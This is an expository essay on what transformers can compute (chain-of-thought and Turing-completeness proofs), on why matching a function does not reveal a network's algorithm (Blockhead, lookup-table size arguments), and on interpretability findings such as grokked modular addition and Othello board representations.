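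In Li and colleagues' construction, a chain replaces depth because the network writes the output of one gate at each step. Attention retrieves the values of that gate's inputs from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward step computes the result. If the circuit were the half adder and both inputs were 1, the chain would be 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the outputs of its five gates in order. The network's positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, store the wiring diagram. Every input length needs its own diagram, so this version covers P/poly, a larger class than P in which the program may differ from one length to the next.

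In 2024 Li and colleagues also tested the theory on small networks, each trained from scratch on a single task for up to a million steps, with 64 fresh examples per step. The experiments are dated as a measure of what language models can do, but they isolate the effect of the chain of thought well. On rearrangements of five objects, networks that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task well.

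Li and colleagues tested whether the chain helped only by giving the networks more information during training. They trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back as input. These networks did worse than the ones with a real chain, especially when they had few layers. The same pattern appeared for repeated squaring with remainders and for evaluating circuits, two other tasks that seem to require many successive steps. For networks without a chain, adding numbers modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, was much easier than these tasks.

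To save time, the researchers gave each network the correct chain up to a given point and checked whether it predicted the next token. They counted an example as solved only if every prediction was right. They point out that this method can only understate how often a network would reach the right answer by itself, since the network could occasionally recover from a wrong step.

The content of the tokens matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and others, in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Under the theory, a plausible reason is that dots carry no intermediate results from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that even polynomially many padding tokens leave a fixed-depth transformer inside TC0.

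### Turing completeness and its first proof for transformers

The results about P apply only to chains of limited length. Without that limit, one can ask whether a transformer could carry out any possible computation. The usual standard is Turing completeness, the ability to simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a current state and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, and the table determines what symbol to write there, which state to enter, and whether to move left or right.

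Pérez, Marinković and Barceló gave the first proof that a transformer can be Turing complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their transformer used hard attention, which takes information only from the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax to blend information from many positions. It also stored numbers with unlimited precision, so that it could give every position a different number however long the text. They showed that their transformer is not Turing complete if its precision is fixed.

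*Big Bird* (2020) extended the proof to networks in which each token attends to only some of the others, but called the assumption of unlimited precision unrealistic. Much of the later work tries to replace that assumption with one closer to how real networks operate.

### The context window as a queue

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits. It imitates a Post machine, a model of computation that the logician Emil Post described in 1936. A Post machine stores its data in a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front, then looks up that symbol and its current state in a finite table to find what to add at the back and which state to enter next.

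A context window of limited length behaves like a queue. When the model adds a token at the end, the oldest token drops out at the beginning. Li and Wang keep the queue at a constant length, equal to the window's. Each token in their transformer stands for a symbol paired with a state.

The network needs only one layer and one attention head. Its positional encoding marks the oldest token in the window with a 2, the newest with a 1 and all the others with a 0. Hard attention selects the token with the highest number, so the head copies the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token supplies the state. The feed-forward step then implements the machine's table and produces the next pair of symbol and state.

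A machine that adds 1 to a binary number makes a small example. It has two working states, "carry" and "done", and these rules:

- In the carry state, a 1 at the front adds a 0 at the back, and the machine stays in the carry state.
- In the carry state, a 0 at the front adds a 1 at the back, and the machine enters the done state.
- In the done state, the machine copies the digit from the front to the back.
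- In either state, the marker # at the front adds a # at the back, and the machine stops.

The number 3 is 011 in binary. The machine needs the digits in reverse order, so the window starts as 1 1 0 #, with the state "carry":

| Step | Window, oldest token first | State | Symbol at the front | Symbol added | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 # | carry | 1 | 0 | carry |
| 2 | 1 0 # 0 | carry | 1 | 0 | carry |
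| 3 | 0 # 0 0 | carry | 0 | 1 | done |
| 4 | # 0 0 1 | done | # | # | stop |

The window now contains 0 0 1 #. Reversing the digits gives 100, which is 4 in binary.

Changing one rule turns this adder into a counter. If the marker always returns the machine to the carry state instead of stopping it, each trip around the window adds another 1. A window of four tokens is enough to count through all eight three-digit binary numbers. With 31 tokens, the same rules would count through more than a billion numbers. The chain of generated tokens would be very long, but the network would never need more than the last 31.

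To imitate a Turing machine, the Post machine keeps the tape's contents in its queue and cycles through them to reach the cell it needs. This is slow because the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to t × s to simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), reduces the number of tokens per simulated step from about s to about sᶜ, where c can be as close to zero as one likes if the network has enough layers and attention heads.

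Li and Wang's main theorem is WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], where n is the length of the input and s(n) is an amount of memory that is at least n. It means that a transformer of constant size with a context window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with tape proportional to s(n), with no time limit on either. The Post machine is used to show that the transformer can solve every problem the Turing machine can. The converse is straightforward, because a Turing machine can store the tokens in the window and do the network's arithmetic.

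The window therefore has to grow only with the memory a problem requires, even if the solution takes far more steps. But part of the network has to change with the window, because each window length needs its own positional encoding to move the mark for the oldest token. The theorem's construction also relies on hard attention.

### Softmax, rounding and summaries

In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues replaced hard attention with softmax. Softmax spreads some weight over every token, which makes it difficult to find one exact position on a tape. Counting is easier, because an average over the text depends on how often a token occurs. The researchers therefore had the transformer imitate a counter machine, which has only a finite table of rules and a few whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero.

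Their proof multiplies the attention scores by log n so that attention stays sharp as the text grows. Inputs in which the order of symbols matters also require relative positional encodings, which depend on how far apart two tokens are. The simulation is very inefficient. According to a comparison in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), the chain grows exponentially with the number of simulated steps, and the precision grows linearly.

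Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to the networks that companies use. It combines softmax with heavily rounded numbers, and it needs only about as many tokens as the Turing machine takes steps. But the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the length of the longest computation it has to handle, so each network can only handle computations up to a certain length. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

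They also analysed summarised chain of thought, in which the model writes a stretch of reasoning, condenses it into a summary and continues from the summary alone. OpenAI's compaction in the ARC-AGI-3 games works similarly. With summaries, the context has to hold only what the computation still needs, so the size of the network depends on the memory required, not the number of steps.

| Proof | Attention | Precision | What changes as computations get longer |
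|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | The number of digits in use |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Constant | The context window and its positional encoding |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, with scores multiplied by log n | Grows with the number of steps | Precision and a very long chain |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Low, with rounding | Depth and width, logarithmically |

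*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. This seems to contradict the results above, but it rests on stricter assumptions. The whole network, including its positional encoding, stays fixed and must handle inputs of every length. With limited precision, the position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. The network then fails on tasks such as adding a long string of 1s, where every extra term changes the answer. Li and Wang avoid this problem by adjusting the positional encoding to the window.

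Qiao and colleagues also explain why unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem. In a network with L layers, changing one earlier token in an input of length n changes the final scores by at most

C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C is a constant for that network. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a single digit in a very long sum has almost no effect on the scores, although it changes the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by log n to get around such dilution.

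The same paper proves that an agent can be Turing complete. An agent here is a system in which software repeatedly calls transformers and gives them simple tools and an external memory. Each call then needs to handle only a small part of the problem.

Under other assumptions, transformers are much weaker. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design, where one stack of layers processes the input and another writes the output. Without positional encodings and with ordinary floating-point numbers, such a network can recognise whether an input has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. If it never stops writing, its output eventually falls into a loop. Most current language models have a single stack and encode positions, so this result does not apply to them directly. But it shows that the claim "transformers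 are Turing complete" is incomplete without its assumptions.

### What Turing completeness does not establish

Even if a transformer is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation, it doesn't follow that it can understand. Some very simple systems are Turing complete too, such as counter machines and Rule 110. Rule 110 is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the row starts in a suitable pattern, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the row understands English.

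Turing completeness is still relevant to the objection that understanding requires a computation the transformer architecture cannot perform. If any algorithm can perform that computation, the proofs show that suitable transformers could do so too, given enough memory and time. The critic would then have to argue that the resources are unrealistic or that training never produces the right weights. Someone who thinks that understanding is not a matter of computation can accept all the theorems.

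No physical machine has unlimited memory, so no real transformer is literally Turing complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that real context windows have a large but fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. Strictly speaking, a model with such a window is a finite-state machine, as is a laptop, because it can be in only a finite number of states. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full window could hold any of 10^1,280,000 different texts, so we can infer very little about which problems a model can solve from the fact that it is finite.

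Li and Wang also conclude from their theorem that a single transformer could run a universal search method, devised by Leonid Levin, that tries out possible programs for solving a problem. They suggest that this gives a network of constant size enough expressive power, in principle, for a form of general reasoning. But Levin's method is fast only in a mathematical sense that ignores constant factors, which can be astronomically large. Someone would also have written the search procedure into the network's weights, so the example is little evidence about models that learn from text.

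### Universal approximation

People make a similar mistake with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a well-known version in 1989, showing that a network with one layer of hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, given enough neurons. People who call a network a "universal function approximator" usually have this result in mind, whether they mean to praise the network or dismiss it.

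A network can approximate a curve with a staircase built from perceptrons that each switch from 0 to 1 at a different value of x. The network multiplies each perceptron's output by a suitable amount and adds the results to a constant. Nine perceptrons produce a staircase with ten levels, which can stay within 0.1 of x² for every x between 0 and 1. With 99 perceptrons, the error can stay below 0.01.

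Outside that range, the approximation may be useless. When x is 3, the correct value is 9, but the ten-level staircase is still at its top level of about 0.9. The theorem also does not establish how many neurons a difficult function would need or whether training would find the right weights. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate continuous functions over a bounded range, and that is no reason to think polynomials understand anything. The theorem about neural networks does not support the critic either, because it covers very complicated functions as well as simple ones.

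### From possible weights to trained networks

The expressivity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training a language model may never produce them. In most of the proofs, the researchers choose the weights by hand. Brösamle and Eckstein wrote software that turns a description of a Turing machine into a working transformer without any training.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a network that learns from all inputs up to a sufficient length will also be right on longer ones. But their proof assumes an idealised procedure that searches for a simple network matching every example, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to find one. Brösamle and Eckstein write that expressivity does not generally imply learnability, and give the example of regular languages, which transformers can recognise in theory but often have difficulty learning.

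Their own experiment shows how the theory can still be useful. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by depth-first search, which tries a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction and then goes back. Models that summarised their work reliably solved very hard puzzles as long as the summaries kept the context short. Models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed when the context got too long. Larger models did better on long contexts, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

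Merrill and Sabharwal compared theory and training more directly in their 2025 paper. They trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects without a chain of thought, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The networks learned from 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each network size, the researchers recorded the furthest position at which the best network was still at least 95% accurate.

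Depth mattered far more than width. According to a line fitted to the results, networks with 6 layers could handle about 23 rearrangements, and those with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the number of rearrangements required roughly five more layers, reasonably close to the four in the theoretical construction. Doubling the network's width allowed it to handle only about seven more rearrangements. The one-pass limit on serial work therefore appears in trained networks as well as in proofs.

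The trained networks also handled far more rearrangements than the 16 that the construction guarantees with 24 layers. The construction must be exact and work for every regular language, whereas the networks learned only one task and could make some errors. Even so, they must have found a method for this task that needs fewer layers, though their accuracy scores do not show what it was.

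## Why knowing the function does not tell us the algorithm

Accuracy scores can't identify a network's method, because many different algorithms can compute the same function. The same problem arises whenever someone describes a system only by its inputs and outputs.

### Two ways to multiply

Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a table with a row for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers. The other uses the method that children learn at school. To multiply 34 by 27, it multiplies 34 by 7 one digit at a time, carrying the 2 from 28, to get 238. It then multiplies 34 by 20 to get 680, and adds the two results to get 918. The two programs give the same answer for all 10,000 pairs, so on this range they compute the same function.

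As numbers get longer, a multiplication table grows much faster than the work required by the school method. For numbers of up to n digits, a complete table needs 10²ⁿ rows. The school method needs at most n² single-digit multiplications, plus some carrying and adding, and it always uses the same 100 single-digit products. For ten-digit numbers, the table needs 10²⁰ rows, while the school method needs at most 100 single-digit multiplications.

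The table and the school method also differ outside the original range. If a user asks for 134 × 27, the table has no row for it, but the school method gives 3,618 without new instructions. They would also differ in their mistakes. One wrong row in the table makes one answer wrong, whereas a program that used the school method but stored 7 × 8 as 54 would get 17 × 8, 70 × 80 and many other problems wrong.

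If one pupil had memorised the 10,000 answers and another had learned the method, a teacher would probably say that only the second had grasped multiplication, even if both got full marks. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) suggests that much of what we call knowledge also depends on having a method. Knowing Spanish, on this account, means having an internal algorithm that can answer a large and perhaps unlimited set of questions in a reasonable time. This would explain why someone who can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 may be unable to name the prime factors of 1,591, since the two tasks concern the same fact but require different algorithms.

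Larger numbers would expose the table, but they would not always identify the algorithm. A third program could use the formula

x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

You can multiply two numbers by squaring their sum, subtracting the square of their difference, and dividing by four. For 34 and 27, this is (61² − 7²) / 4, or (3,721 − 49) / 4, which is 918. The formula gives the same answer as the school method for every pair of whole numbers, so you can't tell from correct answers alone which method was used. Training can also produce unexpected methods. For example, a small network trained on clock arithmetic learned to add using sine and cosine waves.

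Scientists face a similar problem when they use machine learning to infer mechanisms in nature. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations over the range that the data cover, so accurate predictions are not enough to show that scientists have found the real one.

The essay *Artificial Addition* imagines a world in which every pocket calculator looks up sums in a stored table that covers numbers up to a hundred. Many philosophers there argue that these calculators only simulate addition and that no machine can really count. Their doubts are reasonable for table lookup, but they wrongly extend what is true of that one algorithm to all machines, including any that contain an adder circuit.

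### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. He called the top level "computational", though "task" is a clearer name here.

| Level | Question | Multiplying program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What does the system compute, and why? | The product of two numbers | Probabilities for the next token |
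| Algorithm | What representations and steps does it use? | Stored table, school method or the formula with squares | Known only in part |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | A chip, or a person with a pencil | Chips that multiply matrices |

"It's just a function" describes a neural network at the task level, and "it's just matrix multiplication" describes it near the implementation level. Both can be true while the algorithm remains unknown. Kelly (2026) makes the same point in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, arguing that calling a language model a pattern matcher describes the objective that shaped it in training but not the system that training produced. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river takes the course it does. Kelly still thinks that language models encode patterns of reasoning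 without being reasoners.

A network's weights in principle contain everything about how it works, and anyone who has them can trace every multiplication. But these billions of multiplications are unlabeled, so to find the algorithm, someone still has to work out what the numbers represent and which steps matter, much as an engineer would with the wiring of an unfamiliar chip.

### Whether we already understand neural networks

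This gap was openly disputed in May 2026. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the common claim that nobody knows how neural networks work, calling it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that we know the networks' structure because people designed and built them, and that we also know what the networks are for and which function their makers want them to approximate. They accept that networks behave in ways experts can't predict, but say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand well enough. They believe that talk of mystery mainly helps to sell AI.

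In Marr's terms, they are describing the task and the implementation. Kelly agrees that both are well understood but considers the algorithm "poorly characterised". The disagreement is partly about the word "understand", as Guest and colleagues suggest when they complain that it is not a technical term in these discussions. An engineer who knows what a chess program is for and has its machine code understands it in one sense, but may not know how many moves ahead it looks.

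Guest and colleagues also ask why understanding one artificial neuron should not amount to understanding thousands. The half adder suggests that we must also understand how they are connected. Someone who fully understands a NAND gate still has to trace the wiring between five of them to discover that they add. This takes a few minutes for five gates, but nobody has done it for all the billions of weights in a large language model.

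The warning against mystery is still worth heeding, because not knowing a network's algorithm is no reason to think it is sophisticated, but it is no reason to assume it is crude either. The function that developers want a network to approximate may also differ from the one it computes, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the stored table from arithmetic to conversation. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and he was arguing against a behaviourist view that a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. The best-known test of this ability is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

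Block supposes the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types the sentence that follows.

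Philosophers now call this machine "Blockhead". It would answer every question sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

One objection is that every computer owes its abilities to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents helped to form them. He adds in a footnote that Blockhead would be no more intelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, because what it does with the list is so elementary.

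Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human being. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but have a very different psychology, and he thinks denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism. So a critic who uses Block's argument against a transformer has to show that it lacks whatever Blockhead lacks, not merely that it differs from a brain. Block calls what Blockhead lacks "richness" of information processing, and admits that he can't say much about what this richness consists of.

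Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent. Some reject the lesson Block draws from the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to his paper, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its internal processes. If that is right, critics of language models need evidence about behaviour.

If Block is right, both sides need evidence about the algorithm. Suppose the programmers predicted Aunt Bertha's replies perfectly. For that hour, she and the machine would compute the same function from the conversation so far to the next sentence, yet only she would be intelligent. A critic therefore can't rely on the function alone. A defender can't show that a network understands by pointing to a good conversation either, since Blockhead would also produce one.

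### How large the table would have to be

Real machines have too little storage to run some algorithms. Block himself discusses this problem, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences. He assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the list needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries.

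The calculation for a language model is similar. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so a complete table would need

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰ rows.

Most of these prompts would be gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

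Now compare this with Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. Millière and Buckner give the size of its largest version as 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It also takes 16 bits to specify one token out of 50,000. So even if a table stored nothing but a single next token for each prompt, the same 140 gigabytes would hold only 70 billion rows:

| Table | Rows needed | Rows needed for each row that fits |
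|---|---|---|
| Every prompt of 100 tokens | 10⁴⁷⁰ | About 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| Ten sensible tokens at each position | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 10⁸⁹ |

A table with seventy billion rows would cover every sensible prompt of ten tokens, but not of eleven. A model a thousand times larger would cover prompts only three tokens longer.

Training could not fill the table either. Llama 2's training text contained 2 trillion tokens, so it included at most 2 trillion different stretches of 100 tokens, a negligible fraction of 10¹⁰⁰. Many of the questions people ask do appear in the training text, but a table copied from that text has no row for a new prompt. A network that does well on many new prompts must be using something those prompts have in common with others, so it can't just be retrieving rows.

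If the network contains the complete table in compressed form, as a critic might suggest, it still has to compute its answers. A table can shrink this much only if some short procedure can regenerate its rows, and running that procedure is computation. The school method is a compressed multiplication table in this sense, and the pupil who memorised 10,000 answers does not have it.

### Whether the size matters philosophically

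Aaronson supposes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table of every possible conversation up to that length could not fit inside the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer with enough memory could follow it. Anyone trying to prove that a computer could never pass the Turing Test would therefore have to argue about resources rather than computability, for instance by claiming that any successful program must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does. Each extra token multiplies the number of rows, whereas the work in the school method of multiplication grows only with the square of the number of digits.

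Some of Searle's critics use the same distinction to reply to the Chinese Room. They argue that Searle encourages us to picture a very simple program, something like a giant lookup table. They grant that such a table would not understand Chinese, but consider the table irrelevant because it could never exist. To explain how a compact, efficient program could hold the same conversation, they say, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

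If this reply is correct, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters to the philosophy of mind as well as to engineering. An enormous program would lack a mind even if it behaved identically to a compact program that had one. Aaronson finds the idea "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that size would also affect behaviour, because a person with ordinary mental abilities could not search an exponentially large table quickly enough to keep the people outside believing that a Chinese speaker was in the room.

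According to 3:AM Magazine, the computer scientist Hector Levesque developed a similar argument with a simpler room, where a person uses a book to add twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values. A usable book would have to contain a method, and a person who memorised it would have learned to add. Levesque concludes that even this behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities. The example is a good argument against a book that lists every answer, but his conclusion seems too strong, because a calculator can add the same numbers and few people would say it has mental qualities.

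Block replies to all such calculations that Blockhead only needs to be logically possible. The behaviourist's definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so an imaginary counterexample can refute it. He also considers adding a requirement that an intelligent system reply sensibly without using exponentially growing resources. He points out that this puts a condition on what happens inside the system, and so concedes psychologism.

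Block also doubts that the amendment goes far enough. A computer could imitate a person by calculating the motion of every particle in that person's body, with no exponential growth as the conversation got longer. He is inclined to say that this machine would not be intelligent either, although he admits that his argument for this is incomplete. If he is right, ruling out the table does not show that a system understands.

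The counting argument therefore does not refute Block's conceptual point that, in some imaginable world, a system could behave well without being intelligent. But nobody could build a complete table in the actual world, so good answers to a wide range of new questions are strong evidence that a system is not using one. Many other algorithms could still produce those answers.

### Partial tables and shallow rules

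Block himself proposed one of those algorithms. To match ordinary people, who misread sentences and lose interest, he suggests a machine that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. ELIZA, about 200 lines long in one version, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. ELIZA could respond to sentences that were new to it, so a program's ability to do this is, on its own, weak evidence that it understands them.

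Language models memorise some of their training data. Lawsuits against OpenAI have documented cases in which its models reproduced long passages of copyrighted text. Millière and Buckner also cite experiments in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items. The labels followed no principle, so the networks must have memorised them. A model could therefore do very well on a published exam by recalling the answers, which is why researchers worry about "contamination", the presence of test questions in training data.

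Millière and Buckner treat the lookup table as the default hypothesis, but argue that language models can also blend patterns from their training flexibly enough to produce something new. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may recall one answer and work out the next, as people do. Even the school method of multiplication relies on a memorised table of 100 products, and it is a method because of how it combines them.

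Shallow rules are harder to detect than memorised answers because they also work on new questions. Imagine a fourth multiplication program with only two rules. It finds the last digit of the answer by multiplying the last digits of the two numbers, and it estimates the size of the answer by rounding both numbers to the nearest ten and multiplying them. For 34 × 27, the last digit is 8, because 4 × 7 is 28, and the answer is near 30 × 30, or 900. On a multiple-choice test offering 618, 913, 918 and 1,208, the program would correctly choose 918. It could get a high score on thousands of problems it had never seen without being able to multiply.

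An examiner could catch this program by asking it to write out the answer, since the closest it could come is 908. But a program with dozens of better rules might pass that test too. The examiner would then have to look at its steps to see whether it was multiplying.

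## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network uses them. Researchers have found general procedures in some networks, shallow rules in others, and often both in the same network.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. To test whether a model detects hostility in film reviews, for instance, they might record its activity on thousands of labelled reviews and train a probe on the recordings. If the probe also succeeds on new reviews, the activity contains information about hostility.

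The network may still make no use of that information. Suppose an engineer adds a wire to the half adder that carries a copy of input A and leads nowhere. A probe on the wire could read A perfectly, yet cutting the wire would not affect the sum. A complex probe can also compute a fact itself from data that the network merely passes along. Researchers therefore alter the internal activity while keeping the input the same, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the information.

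Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an intervention by researchers at Anthropic on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped each unit would stand for one thing, which they call a feature. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

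Interventions can mislead too. The experiment set a feature to ten times its normal maximum, so it shows that the feature can influence answers but not how much it usually does. An intervention that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because later parts of the network may compensate. This happens in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, when researchers suppress one of the parts that copy a person's name into the output. Beckmann and Queloz add that sparse autoencoders are disputed, because some of the features these tools find reflect statistical accidents or fail to generalise.

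A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a procedure. Researchers trace a circuit by working out what each part represents and then intervening to check which parts affect which, much as one might trace the wiring between NAND gates.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the whole algorithm that a single-layer transformer had learned. The network was tiny even by the standards of the time, but it is still one of the clearest cases of a network that stops memorising and starts to calculate.

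The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as a copied table would. They kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

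A table of 3,830 answers doesn't contain the other 8,939, so the network must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. In the simplest version, 60 is 60/113 of a turn and 70 is 70/113. Together they make 130/113 of a turn, which leaves the hand in the same place as 17/113. Adding the angles therefore restarts the count at 113 without a separate step.

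The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113, and k is how many times the hand goes round as the number rises from 0 to 113. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.

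With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as that maximum. If k is 14, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one less than 113. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the candidate that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

Interventions confirmed the account. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose significantly. When they kept only those frequencies, the error fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

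The network changed from memorising to calculating more gradually than its test scores improved. It memorised the training pairs during roughly the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built up the trigonometric method while still holding the memorised answers, and its test results hardly improved. After that, the memorised answers faded and the test results jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, because the general method needs smaller weights than the stored answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never generalised.

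The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its authors warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings can lead to different mechanisms even on this task.

The choice of mathematical tool can hide a network's method. Earlier researchers had found a confusing mixture of frequencies in networks that learned modular multiplication, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to a tool designed for addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals that the networks convert each product into a sum. For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, they can be multiplied by adding 2 and 3 and taking the fifth power, which is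 5. The ordinary product is 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.

### A board that was not in the training data

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of the squares played. The lists did not include the rules, the layout of the board or the colour of any disc.

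On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was only 0.02%, so the network wasn't simply recalling games.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. A complex probe on the seventh layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But simple linear probes, which can only weigh and add the network's activity, got more than 20% wrong even on the trained network. The complex probe may have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network.

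*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and linear probes can read this accurately. To work out a disc's color, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which works like XOR, and no linear probe can compute XOR.

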